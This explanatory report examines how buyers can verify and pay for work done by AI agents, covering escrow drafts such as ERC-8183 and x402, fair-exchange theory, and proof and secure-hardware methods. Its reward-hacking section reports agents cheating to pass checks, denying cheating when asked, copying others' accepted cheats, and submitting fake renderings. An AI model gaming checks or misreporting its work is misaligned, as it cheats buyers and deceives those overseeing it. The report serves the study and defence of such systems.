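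Different histories can easily produce the same valid record. ERC-8183, a draft Ethereum standard for escrowed jobs, allows a seller to identify its work by an ordinary link. An image seller might submit a link to a folder, and the escrow pays $4,000 once the authorised evaluator approves. The folder could hold good images, or blank files that the evaluator never opened. The blockchain records the same link, approver and payment in either case.

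An approval can still be useful evidence. Suppose 90% of orders are good, and the evaluator approves 95% of good work and 20% of bad work. An approved order is then good about 98% of the time. If the evaluator approves everything, an approved order is good only 90% of the time. But a single approval looks the same from either evaluator, so the buyer needs outside information about how often the evaluator makes mistakes.

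With more evidence, a record can settle whether the work met a particular condition. Let *y* be the delivered work and ψ the acceptance condition, with ψ(*y*) = 1 if the work passes. The record needs a fingerprint computed from the contents of *y*, so that nobody can substitute other files, and a proof that ψ(*y*) = 1. If the payer checks the proof and the proof method is sound, no history with ψ(*y*) = 0 can produce a valid record, so two histories with the same valid record can't differ on that condition.

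A valid proof establishes only what ψ requires. If ψ requires 10,000 images at least 1,024 pixels wide, the proof establishes the number and the width, but not whether the labels are accurate or whether the images suit phone searches. A fingerprint without a proof establishes less, but anyone who kept the files can later use it to show that those files were the ones delivered, and can test them again.

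The researchers tested this on a task that a program can verify exactly, computing the fingerprint of a document. They took 64 correct pieces of work and made two bad versions of each, one with altered input evidence and one with a substituted answer. An escrow that required only an authorised address's approval paid for all 128 bad versions. When the escrow required a check of the work itself, it rejected all 128 and paid for the 64 correct ones. The result shows the value of making payment depend on the work, but not how often such a check will be available, since document fingerprints are about the easiest work to check.

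### Passing the test without doing the task

Even a proof of conformity shows only that the acceptance condition was met, and an agent may meet it without doing the job. Researchers call this reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent.

How often agents cheat varies widely between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Each of 20 models works through 25 scenarios, and its score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest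 rate, 62.8%, and that the scenarios span 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant.

If those rates carried over to image orders and every cheated order were worthless, the average loss on $4,000 would be $32 with GPT-6.2 Astra and about $2,500 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The buyer normally doesn't choose the seller's model and may be unable to find out which one it is. Some of the cheaper models are probably not the safest. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst performers. The scenarios also involve agents working for their own users, whereas a seller's agent doesn't work for the buyer, and a dishonest seller could tell it to cheat.

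Cheating rates can change quickly between releases. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment. The later GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 1.1% of runs on Gray Swan's test. The two tests differ, so the figures don't measure the improvement, but a buyer relying on a model's reputation from last summer could badly overestimate or underestimate how often the current release cheats.

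When cheating is common, a recorded pass is weak evidence of an honest solution. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. Under the basic instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved only 26.1% of the tasks without cheating, so only about 63% of passes were honest. The strictest instructions cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still obtained passes by cheating, and for four models the instructions sometimes made matters worse. Forbidding cheating in an order is therefore worthwhile but not enough by itself.

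Asking an agent afterwards whether it cheated doesn't help much. According to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks; all five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts an action as cheating if it is outside the permitted scope or the rules explicitly prohibit it. AISI describes its rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases.

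Cheating can also spread between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's submission. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was marked as rejected. On new problems, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

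These agents were teammates rather than competing sellers, but the finding matters for any marketplace that publishes accepted work as a guide. If the marketplace accepts one bad submission, other sellers' agents can learn from it. Removing the submission may help more than attaching a warning to it.

### Where tests and human judgment disagree

An agent's work can pass a test and still disappoint, even if the agent didn't cheat. In a study by METR (2026), four maintainers of three open-source software projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes. The changes came from five models and addressed 95 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that grades code with automated tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted and approved only 68% of them, which gives some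 idea of how much such judgments vary.

Even after adjusting for this variation, the researchers estimated that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some rejections were for style, and others were for code that broke something else or didn't fix the original problem. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and had one attempt with no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work. Newer models that can respond to criticism may well do better. The study is still good evidence that the tests omitted much of what maintainers care about.

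Those tests erred mostly by being too lenient. In a small check of changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, METR found a valid change for only one issue. But tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that the tests accompanying a code change are often written to validate that specific change, so they may reject a different solution that works equally well. If a seller agrees that payment depends on passing such a test, it could do the job and go unpaid.

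Human approval is also a token, and sometimes a weak one. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,262 attempts by coding agents to make software run faster. In one case, the agent reported cutting a calculation from about six seconds to 70 milliseconds. Two maintainers looked at the change, one approved it, and the project adopted it within 1.1 hours, but nobody reported repeating the measurement.

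The researchers reran 30 adopted changes. Eighteen delivered the promised improvement, three fell short of it, and nine gave no significant gain or made the software slower. They had picked changes that came with altered tests, so these proportions may not apply to all adopted work. Approval was also more common for agents with a good record in the same project, at 70% compared with 31–37%. It is sensible to trust a supplier that has done well before, but its record gives the buyer little information about the latest delivery.

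Giving agents complete jobs and having people judge the results measures outcomes better. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark built from real freelance projects. According to 凤凰网's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on the benchmark's July 2026 update, it has 240 projects from fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Professionals took a median of 11.5 hours to complete one. Human reviewers compare each AI submission with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

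The best agent met a paying client's standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5 did so on 16.1% the following July. Agents are improving very quickly on this measure, but most projects still fell short in July.

The same report describes a 3D modelling job for which GPT-5.5 submitted fake renderings. The pictures didn't match the model, and reviewers could discover this only by opening the 3D file and examining its geometry. The submission would have passed an acceptance condition that required "five renderings of the finished model".

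The research group Epoch AI found a similar gap in its own office work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the leading models averaged 65% on scoring guides for tasks such as graphic design and research planning. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models tested in November, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A payment program with a pass mark of 60% would have paid for the average result, even if the missing 35% made the work unusable.

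### Quality that appears late or never

The reviewers in these studies could at least judge the work when they received it. Economists call something an experience good if the buyer learns its quality only by using it, and a credence good if the buyer may never learn its quality. The studio photographs are experience goods, because the buyer discovers the problem a week later, when its search tool fails. A security review is closer to a credence good. If no one breaks in during the following year, the review may have been excellent, or no one may have tried to break in.

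Many software faults appear late. Of the 30 adopted changes that Qi and colleagues reran, 14 altered how the program behaved on inputs that the tests didn't cover. Such a change might work well for months until a customer enters one of those inputs.

Delaying payment helps only if faults appear before the payment is due. Suppose a hidden fault in the images takes 90 days on average to appear, with the same chance of appearing each day. A one-week wait would reveal about 7% of such faults. Waiting 180 days would reveal 86%, but at 10% annual interest the delay would cost the seller nearly $200 on a $4,000 order, and the seller would have to finance its next job before being paid.

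Late faults are also harder to trace. By the time the search tool fails, the buyer may have retrained it, added images from another source or attracted different customers. The seller can plausibly blame any of these. A fingerprint can prove which images the seller delivered, but the buyer must still show that those images caused the failure.

Penalties weaken for the same reason. *SoK* analyses evaluators who might take a bribe to approve bad work, where each has posted a bond, meaning money it loses if it is shown to have cheated. If a fraudulent release needs *t* approvals, the briber stands to gain *g*, and each false approval has a probability *q* of costing the evaluator its bond in time, then a bond *b* deters direct bribery when

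*b* > *g*/(*tq*).

With one evaluator and $4,000 at stake, the bond must be more than $8,000 if half of false approvals are discovered, and more than $80,000 if only 5% are. As *q*, the probability that a false approval is discovered, approaches zero, no affordable bond is large enough. According to the paper, there may be no evidence to support any positive value of *q* for work that depends on judgment.

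### When a cheap test is enough

Not every order needs a test of its final outcome. A cheap, imperfect test can make cheating unprofitable even if it misses much of the bad work.

Let *P* be the price and *C* the seller's cost of doing the job properly. Good work passes with probability *h* and worthless work with probability *m*. A seller that does the work expects *hP* − *C*, and one that submits worthless files at no cost expects *mP*. Honest work pays better when

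*h* − *m* > *C*/*P*.

For the images, *C*/*P* is $2,500/$4,000, or 62.5%. If good work always passes, the test can let through more than a third of worthless submissions and still deter cheating. If good work passes only 90% of the time, the pass rate for worthless submissions must be below 27.5%. The seller's attempts must also be limited. A worthless submission with a 30% chance of passing each time has a 66% chance of passing at least once in three independent tries, so a test that deters cheating when the seller has one attempt may no longer do so if the seller has a right to correct and resubmit its work.

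Repeated trade can work with even less checking. Suppose the buyer pays in full each time, has a 90% chance of wanting another order, and stops buying if it discovers bad work. An honest seller makes $1,500 per order and can expect $15,000 in total profit (1,500/0.1). A seller that always cheats makes $4,000 per order until the buyer catches it or stops for some other reason. If the buyer discovers a fraction *d* of bad orders before placing the next one, the cheating seller can expect 4,000/(0.1 + 0.9*d*) dollars in total. Honesty is more profitable when *d* is above about 19%.

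Repetition works only if the buyer discovers bad work at least some of the time, so it doesn't solve the problem of credence goods. It also works only if a seller can't return under a new name and its agent responds to incentives. The agents in Gray Swan's tests didn't stand to gain $4,000, yet many cheated anyway. Against agents like these, the test is useful mainly as a filter.

Mistakes are more bearable when the stakes are small, but the stakes may not stay small. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the warning that a model's behaviour on minor tasks can indicate worse trouble on important ones. Small orders also add up, since a thousand $5 image orders total $5,000. If they all use the same fixed test, an agent that finds a way around it may be able to cheat on every order. The buyer can reduce this risk with little extra work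 by drawing a new random sample for each order after the seller has delivered.

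## Escrow and the order of payment between agents

Even with a reliable test of the images, the agents must still settle whether payment or delivery comes first. Several proposals for agent payments use escrow, in which a third party or a program holds the money until the seller meets a stated condition. Computer scientists call the underlying problem fair exchange, and they showed decades ago that the two sides cannot solve it by themselves.

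### Why two distrustful parties need a third

Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, in *Fair Exchange*, start with two parties that each hold a digital item and a description of the item they want in return. A fair protocol must complete the swap if both parties are honest and the items match the descriptions. For an honest party, the protocol must always end, in either success or abort, and that party must not lose anything valuable if the other cheats.

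Even and Yacobi proved in 1980 that no protocol between the two parties alone can guarantee a fair exchange, and Pagnia and Gärtner wrote a technical report on the result in 1999. A fair protocol for exchanging money for images would have to finish, so in some round the buyer would first have enough information to use the images. The seller doesn't trust the buyer, so it would take part in that round only if it had secured the money in an earlier one. But after that earlier round, the seller would have the money and the buyer wouldn't have the images. The seller could stop there, so the protocol would be unfair.

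Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that fair exchange is impossible without an identified participant that everyone trusts in advance, even when messages arrive on a known schedule. But *Two Party Fair Exchange* describes a scheme that meets "a notion of Strong Fairness" with no third party, which suggests that the impossibility result depends on the exact definition of fairness.

The proof also treats each item as all or nothing. If the images are useful in small lots, the agents can trade 100 images for $40, a hundred times, and a cheated party loses at most $40 before it stops trading. This doesn't help a buyer whose search tool needs the full set, or a seller that must spend most of its $2,500 before it can produce the first image.

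### Calling the third party only in a dispute

The simplest solution is to send everything through a trusted third party, which checks the money and the images and then passes them on. The third party must be honest, available and able to tell whether each item matches its description. *Pessimism of the Will, Optimism of the Intellect* (2024) calls this approach foolproof but extremely costly, because every exchange needs the third party. "Optimistic" protocols involve the third party only when something goes wrong, on the assumption that most parties want the deal to succeed.

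An optimistic protocol for the image order, adapted from one that Pagnia and colleagues describe, could work as follows:

1. The seller encrypts the images with a random key, then encrypts that key so that only the third party can read it. It sends both to the buyer, with a signed commitment to the order.
2. The buyer checks the signature and pays.
3. The seller sends the key, and the buyer opens the images.

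If the seller takes the money and never sends the key, the buyer can ask the third party to recover it from the encrypted copy. But the buyer has paid for a sealed package, and if the images aren't in it, the third party may be able to prove that the seller cheated but can't supply the images. A third party that inspected and sealed the images itself could guarantee them, but it would have to handle every order.

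The protocol also needs a way to end the exchange when one party stops responding. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner, in *Optimistic Fair Exchange of Digital Signatures*, point out that earlier protocols used time limits, which left one party waiting if they were too long and exposed the other to cheating if they were too short. Their protocol lets either party end the exchange at any time by contacting the third party. *Towards Fairness of Cryptocurrency Payments* (2016) describes the two requests a party can make in protocols of this kind. It can ask the third party to abort, after which the third party will never complete that exchange, or ask for the missing item, which it receives only if its own item is as described and neither party has aborted. The third party must still be honest, and each party must be able to reach it eventually.

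A blockchain program can take over some of this work. *Recurring Contingent Service Payment* (2022) explains that the parties then have to trust the program and the network that runs it, rather than a single organisation. *FileBounty* (2020) describes one such system, FairSwap, in which the seller sends encrypted files directly to the buyer and reveals the key on the blockchain, and a "judge" program rules on complaints against the seller.

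All these protocols assume that someone can check an item against its description. Pagnia and colleagues say this problem is often neglected, and that a program can't verify a promise as vague as "high performance". They also note that one party can check the items while another exchanges them. Agent escrow systems usually separate these roles, with a program holding the money and someone else judging the work.

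### x402 and two ways to lose ten cents

x402 has no escrow in its default form. HTTP, the protocol that web browsers and servers use, has a status code, 402, for "Payment Required", which x402's announcement of its second version describes as long dormant. The server sends this code with its price. According to Polygon's *How it works*, it then verifies the agent's signed payment, either itself or through a facilitator, settles it on the blockchain and returns the resource with a receipt.

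A server can verify a signed payment before it receives the money, so it has to choose whether to do the work before or after settlement. One x402 library's documentation on Hex, a package site, describes an "authorization" flow in which the server does the work first. This makes sense when the price depends on usage, because the server can't know the exact amount until it has finished. The agent authorises a maximum, and the server charges the actual amount up to that limit. x402 also has "upfront" and "escrow" flows, but this release of the library rejects both because they need different cancellation rules.

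*SoK* tested the effects of payment order. The researchers ran x402's official software on a private copy of an Ethereum network, with a service that computed a document's fingerprint and recorded each completed request. They tried three payment arrangements under 11 conditions, including bad signatures, reused payments, service failures and retries. In two conditions, they made a payment fail after it had passed its initial check.

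| Arrangement | Service performed, payment failed | Payment made, service not performed | Payment used for the wrong resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve first, then settle (default) | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Pay upfront | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Pay upfront, with the request signed too | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 |

Paying upfront eliminated unpaid service, but a payer could then pay and receive nothing, and the retry that the researchers tested didn't fix this. In the wrong-resource case, two resources had the same price, and a payment meant for one could buy the other until the payer also signed the request itself. The researchers built these failures on purpose, so "2 of 2" shows that the failure can happen but doesn't measure how often it happens in real use.

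In the two unpaid cases, the server withheld its answer, so a buyer that wanted only the fingerprint would have gained nothing. But if the request had been to send an email or book a room, the buyer would have benefited without paying.

Other proposals address what happens around an x402 payment. IETF's *x402-lifecycle-fsm* (2026), an internet draft whose May version lapsed in November, argues that x402 defines three messages but no standard sequence of payment states before and after them. IETF's *Payment Auth Scheme* (2026), another draft, proposes a different way to attach payments to web requests. Neither is an established standard, because internet drafts are works in progress that expire within six months. x402 is better established. OSS Korea's *x402 Open Payments. Open Governance* (2026) counts 22,000 sellers in 30 days and dates the launch of x402's new governance under the Linux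 Foundation to July 2026.

### ERC-8183, state by state

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes an escrow program that agents could use for larger orders. The buyer (the "client") locks the money in escrow, the seller (the "provider") submits the work, and an evaluator approves or rejects it. The buyer names the evaluator when it creates the job, and can choose a company, a program or itself.

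| State | What can happen next | Who can stall |
|---|---|---|
| Open | The parties agree on a price, and the buyer funds or cancels the job | Either party, but no money is locked yet |
| Funded | The seller submits work, or the evaluator rejects the job. After expiry, anyone can trigger a refund | The seller, which can leave the buyer's $4,000 locked until expiry |
| Submitted | The evaluator approves or rejects. After expiry, anyone can trigger a refund | The evaluator, which can stay silent until the seller loses its payment |
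| Completed | Nothing: the seller has the money, less any fees | Nobody |
| Rejected | Nothing: the buyer has its money back | Nobody |
| Expired | Nothing: the buyer has its money back | Nobody |

A buyer risks being overcharged even in the Open state. The draft's rules require the buyer to state the price it expects when it funds the job, so that the payment fails if the price changes at the last second. The draft's reference code omits this check and lets only the seller set the price. A seller could raise the price from $4,000 to $5,000 just before the buyer's payment goes through, and the program would take $5,000 if the buyer had authorised it to withdraw that much.

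Once the job is funded, the buyer can't take its money back before expiry unless the evaluator rejects the job. This protects a seller that has started work, but it also lets a seller accept the job and do no work without losing anything. At 10% annual interest, waiting 30 days for the job to expire costs the buyer about $33, plus whatever it loses by not having the images.

The seller faces the larger risk after it submits. Escrow ensures that the money exists, but whether the seller receives it now depends on the evaluator. The seller has spent $2,500, and if the evaluator doesn't respond before expiry, anyone can send the $4,000 back to the buyer. If the buyer is its own evaluator and already has the files, it can keep images worth $6,000 and pay nothing, just as if the seller had delivered first and trusted it to pay.

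The program holds only the money and a short reference to the work, so the parties must arrange separately who receives the image files and when. A careful seller would send them only to an independent evaluator, which would pass them on after approval. If the evaluator disappeared, the seller would lose its payment but could still try to sell the images to someone else.

The buyer can also attach a "hook", an extra program that runs before and after most steps. A hook might check the seller's reputation, but a faulty or malicious one can block approval until the job expires. It can't block the refund, because the draft deliberately exempts refunds from hooks, so the seller should read the hook before accepting the job. The reference code accepts only hooks on an administrator's list, but that administrator can replace the whole escrow program or raise its fees during a job, up to the entire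 payment. The evaluator receives any fee only if it approves the work, which gives it a reason to approve.

Crapis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no dispute process, so a rejection or refund is final. They recommend reputation systems or bonds for valuable jobs. One commenter in the *ERC-8183* discussion thread proposes choosing evaluators by a weighted random draw from those who have posted bonds, so that the buyer can't select its own.

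### What happens when nobody answers

Under ERC-8183, the buyer benefits if the evaluator doesn't respond in time. A letter of credit instead favors the seller, because a bank that misses the deadline in Article 16 loses the right to object to the documents. The draft also sets a single expiry date for both the work and the evaluation, so a seller that submits its images an hour before expiry leaves the evaluator only an hour to review them. A letter of credit has separate time limits for shipping, presenting the documents and examining them.

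*VCAP* (Stone, 2026), a personal proposal published as an internet draft, takes a third approach. It gives an automated verifier 30 minutes by default. If the verifier doesn't respond in time, the money stays in escrow until a person decides. This avoids an automatic mistake but makes the seller wait. An odd optional setting also lets the seller's delivery message skip automated verification and rely on the seller's own word. A marketplace that honoured this setting for unknown sellers would lose most of the benefit of escrow.

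If 90% of submitted work is good and evaluators fail to respond at random, refunding the buyer in those cases wrongs the seller 90% of the time, while paying the seller wrongs the buyer only 10% of the time. But the failures may not be random. Automatic refunds reward a buyer that can stop the evaluator from responding, and automatic payments reward a seller that can overload it with submissions. Whichever party benefits when the evaluator doesn't respond shouldn't control it.

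### Locked money instead of a bank's promise

In letter-of-credit terms, the client in ERC-8183 is the applicant and the provider is the beneficiary. The issuer's job is split between the escrow program, which handles payment, and the evaluator, which handles examination. When the program receives an approval, it checks that the approval came from the right address and that the job is in the right state, but it doesn't check the files or the contract.

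The program also replaces the bank's credit with money the buyer has already locked in. The seller no longer risks a bank failure, but the buyer must put up the whole price at the start. For the coffee importer, locking up $400,000 for 60 days at 10% annual interest would cost about $6,600, compared with roughly $1,000 in bank fees on Mann's estimate. The importer's bank may also require collateral for a letter of credit, but a customer with good credit can often avoid tying up the full amount. For a $4,000 order that takes two weeks, the interest is about $15, and few banks would issue a letter of credit for an order that small.

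The buyer in ERC-8183 can't waive discrepancies unless it is also the evaluator. In the *ERC-8183* discussion thread, one commenter asked why the buyer can't release the funds itself, which would be faster and more private when there is no dispute. This would be a sensible addition, because a buyer that can release the money but not withdraw it gains no power to cheat the seller.

### Paying for bad work and leaving good work unpaid

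*SoK* also tested the ERC-8183 escrow on a private Ethereum network. The job was to compute a document's fingerprint, and the researchers created ten cases for each of four documents. In seven of the ten, everything happened before expiry. Three of these involved bad work, such as a wrong fingerprint or a swapped submission, and four involved good work, including one where the evaluator rejected it and one where the evaluator stayed silent. Across the four documents, there were 12 bad submissions and 16 good ones.

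| How the escrow decided | Bad work paid | Good work paid |
|---|---|---|
| It obeyed the evaluator's address | 12 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| A program checked the fingerprint, but only the evaluator's operator could run it | 0 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| The seller could also run the check | 0 of 12 | 16 of 16 |

The first row shows that the escrow carried out every decision, including the wrong ones. It doesn't show that evaluators approve all bad work or reject half of all good work, because the researchers wrote the evaluator's mistakes into the cases. The second row is the most useful because it separates paying for bad work from leaving sellers unpaid, two failures that are easy to confuse. An objective check stopped payment for bad work but didn't help the unpaid sellers, because the operator could still decline to run it. Those sellers needed access to the check, and making it more accurate wouldn't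 have helped them.

The other three cases for each document concerned late approval. The basic escrow, which still accepts approvals after expiry, paid in 8 of these 12 cases. When an approval and a refund arrive at almost the same time, whichever the blockchain processes first takes effect. The versions with an objective check paid in none of the late cases, so a seller using them should run the check well before the deadline.

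Checking the work on the blockchain also costs more. An ordinary approval used about 82,000 units of gas, the measure of computation that Ethereum charges for, while the fingerprint check used between 248,000 and 1.7 million, depending largely on the length of the document. That may be acceptable for a $4,000 job, but uploading 10,000 images to a blockchain to count them would be impractical.

In a related test, eight AI models computed fingerprints with software tools, and all 64 results were correct. But only 55 of the final answers followed the required format, so a strict escrow would have withheld payment for nine correct results. Eight of the nine came from one small model. A simple rule recovered all nine by extracting the fingerprint from the surrounding text, without changing any values. Article 14(d) treats typing mistakes in a letter of credit similarly.

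The seller should also be able to run the check whenever it lacks a valid approval. In a separate simulation of a sorting task, the seller could run it only after the evaluator had stayed silent or rejected the work. The number of good-work cases without a usable approval fell only from seven to five out of 11. In the remaining five, the evaluator had issued a defective approval, for example one that was out of date or named the wrong task. The escrow did not pay on it, but the seller could not run the check because the evaluator had technically approved the work.

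### Twelve systems and no full guarantee

The same researchers examined the documentation of 12 agent payment systems and standards, and none fully guaranteed that it would reject bad work. Seven offered protection under extra conditions, such as an honest evaluator or trustworthy hardware. The other five offered no protection, including x402 and AP2, which only authorise payments and aren't meant to judge the work.

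None of the 12 systems fully guaranteed that an honest seller could get good work accepted in time and at a known cost. Four offered this conditionally, four did not offer it, and the question didn't apply to the remaining four because they don't accept or reject work. The researchers chose the 12 systems themselves. Their standard was strict, so a system with only conditional protection may still be good enough for a particular job.

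ERC-8183 was among the four that offered sellers no such assurance, because its evaluator can withhold a decision. But the draft already allows the evaluator to be a program. When a program can test a condition, two agents can avoid this problem by naming an evaluator program that either of them can run.

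## Performance that a machine can check

A program can act as the evaluator only if the two agents can write down, before the work starts, a test that good work passes and bad work fails. *SoK* calls a task "objective" if it has such a test and "subjective" if it needs judgment. Many orders mix the two. A program can measure an image's width, but it may take judgment to decide whether a picture labelled "teapot" shows a teapot or a coffee pot.

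### Sorting a list

Suppose a buyer pays an agent to put the list (3, 1, 1, 2) in order. The two agents first record a fingerprint of the list, so that neither can later swap in a different one. The output must then meet two conditions:

- no number is smaller than the one before it
- every number appears exactly as many times as in the original list

The correct answer, (1, 1, 2, 3), meets both. The list (1, 1, 2, 3, 3) is in order but has an extra 3, so a test that checked only the order would accept it. An empty list would also pass, and the seller could collect payment for returning nothing. Also checking which numbers appear, but not how often, isn't enough, because (1, 2, 3) would still pass.

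A program can check the order by going through the list once. To check that the two lists have the same elements, it can pick a random number *r*, subtract each element from *r*, multiply the results for each list and compare the products. With *r* = 10, the original list gives 7 × 9 × 9 × 8 = 4,536. The correct answer gives the same product, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter, while (1, 2, 2, 3) gives 4,032. Two lists with different elements can give the same product for a few values of *r*, so the seller must not know *r* in advance.

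*SoK* simulated payment for sorting every list of up to five numbers drawn from −1, 0 and 1, for a total of 364 lists and 11,648 runs. For any given payment arrangement and type of interference, the outcome was the same for every list. The wrong payments came from how the arrangements obtained and used the verdict.

Four methods can show that a particular program produced a particular output from a particular input. If the program is the acceptance test, the buyer learns that the work passed, but if it is the model that labelled the images, the buyer learns only that the model produced the labels, which may still be wrong.

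### Running the program again

The simplest method is to repeat the computation. The seller hands over the program, the input, any random seed and the output. The checker confirms the input's fingerprint, runs the program and compares the results. The checker doesn't have to trust the seller, but anyone else must either trust the checker or repeat the work. Each check takes about as much computing as the original run, so the method is practical for counting images but not for a week of model training.

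If the job consists of many separate pieces, the checker can repeat a random sample. When a fraction *b* of the pieces is false, repeating *k* of them finds at least one false piece with probability

1 − (1 − *b*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

If a tenth of the pieces are false, a sample of 50 finds one 99.5% of the time.

Repetition fails when an honest seller can't get the same output twice, which is common with AI models. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) explains that a model's results can change with the software used, the number of requests processed together and the order in which numbers are added. Computers round as they go, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* may differ very slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*). That difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the reply may then differ too. Some methods allow for this by checking that the intermediate numbers approximately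 match. But as *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out, these methods work only if the checker has the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and customers of a closed model don't.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a seller convince others that it did a computation correctly without revealing the data behind it. In outline, it works as follows:

1. The two agents agree on a program and translate it into equations.
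2. The seller runs the program and publishes a fingerprint that commits it to every intermediate value.
3. A random challenge, which nobody can know before that commitment, combines the equations into a much smaller test. In practice, both sides usually compute the challenge from the fingerprint.
4. The seller answers the challenge, and the checker verifies the answer.

As with the product of the list, a single false equation makes the test fail for almost every challenge. The checker relies on cryptographic assumptions and on the work having been translated correctly into equations, but it doesn't have to repeat the work or trust a hardware maker.

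The translation can go wrong, for example in how it represents numbers. For speed, Solberg's system, Sable, keeps only the remainder after dividing each number by a prime of about 2.1 billion. This makes 1 and the prime plus 1 the same number, so a dishonest seller might change a value and still satisfy the equations. Sable therefore also has to enforce limits that keep every quantity below the prime.

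Before the buyer pays for the key in an optimistic exchange, the seller could also, in principle, use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its encrypted files contain 10,000 sufficiently wide images. However, *SoK* notes that researchers have found attacks even on repaired versions of such schemes.

### What it costs to prove that a model ran

*Beyond Training* (September 2026) described the cost of such proofs for the largest AI models as orders of magnitude beyond commercial viability, and none of the four vendors it studied offered them. That view of the cost already looks too pessimistic, because two months later Solberg reported proving a 4,096-token request to a 32-billion-parameter open model for 6.4 cents.

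The same month, the AI company Anthropic released FlashProve. The company's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that a provider can commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. For comparison, *NanoZK* (2026), from March, proved parts of single layers in networks no wider than the smallest GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

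| System | What it proved | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sable (Solberg) | 4,096 tokens through a 32-billion-parameter model | 92.5 seconds on one GPU, 41 to 50 times as long as running the model |
| FlashProve (Anthropic) | 1,024-token passages through a 400-billion-parameter model that uses 16 billion for each token | One GPU handles about 111 tokens a second |
| FlashProve-Next (Song) | Random checks on a 0.6-billion-parameter model | 450 seconds of GPU time |
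| *NanoZK* | One feed-forward block of a small model | About 6.3 seconds |

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares published systems and finds proving times of about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token. Some developers also reported slowdowns, which ranged from roughly 10 to 1,000 times.

The systems in the table prove different things, so their figures can't be used to rank them. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof by default checks one token, the most likely next one, while a Sable proof covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the decision to stop. But Sable doesn't hide the model's weights, as FlashProve does, and about 20,000 Sable proofs would leak a closed model. A Sable proof of 4,096 tokens is about 135 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core.

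Both systems prove a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers. On a standard test text, Sable's version had the same most likely next token as the original only 86.3% of the time. A seller that plans to prove its replies must therefore use the whole-number version from the start.

Suppose the image seller labels each picture with a model, and proving each label costs as much as proving Solberg's 4,096-token request. Proving all 10,000 labels would cost $640 and take almost 11 days on one GPU. The buyer would then know which model wrote the labels but not whether they were right. The buyer would probably do better to spend the $640 on checking the labels.

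### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer where even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read or change a running program. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the program's code and signs a report containing the fingerprint and the program's output. The buyer checks that the signature traces back to the hardware's manufacturer and that the fingerprint matches the code it agreed to.

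Secure hardware adds far less overhead than a zero-knowledge proof. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites benchmarks in which the overhead was less than 7%. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes secure hardware as the most widely used approach in industry. Early versions were much more limited, because Intel's SGX had only about 90 megabytes of protected memory. One image-recognition model ran 26 times slower inside SGX, until a more efficient design reduced the slowdown to 1.09 times.

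The buyer has to trust the manufacturer's keys and software, and trust that nobody can extract secrets through side channels such as a chip's timing or power use. Anyone who steals a signing key can produce valid reports about work that never happened. Song adds that these schemes depend on particular chips and don't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

Even a perfect chip can show only that the agreed code ran on the input it received. If that code counts images, it would count 10,000 copies of the same photograph as 10,000 images.

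### Paying unless someone objects

Under optimistic acceptance, the seller posts its result with a bond, and the result stands unless someone challenges it within a fixed period. In one common design, the challenger and the seller compare their computations at the midpoint, then at the midpoint of the half where they began to differ, and so on. For a computation of a billion steps, they find the first disputed step in about 30 comparisons, and a referee repeats only that step.

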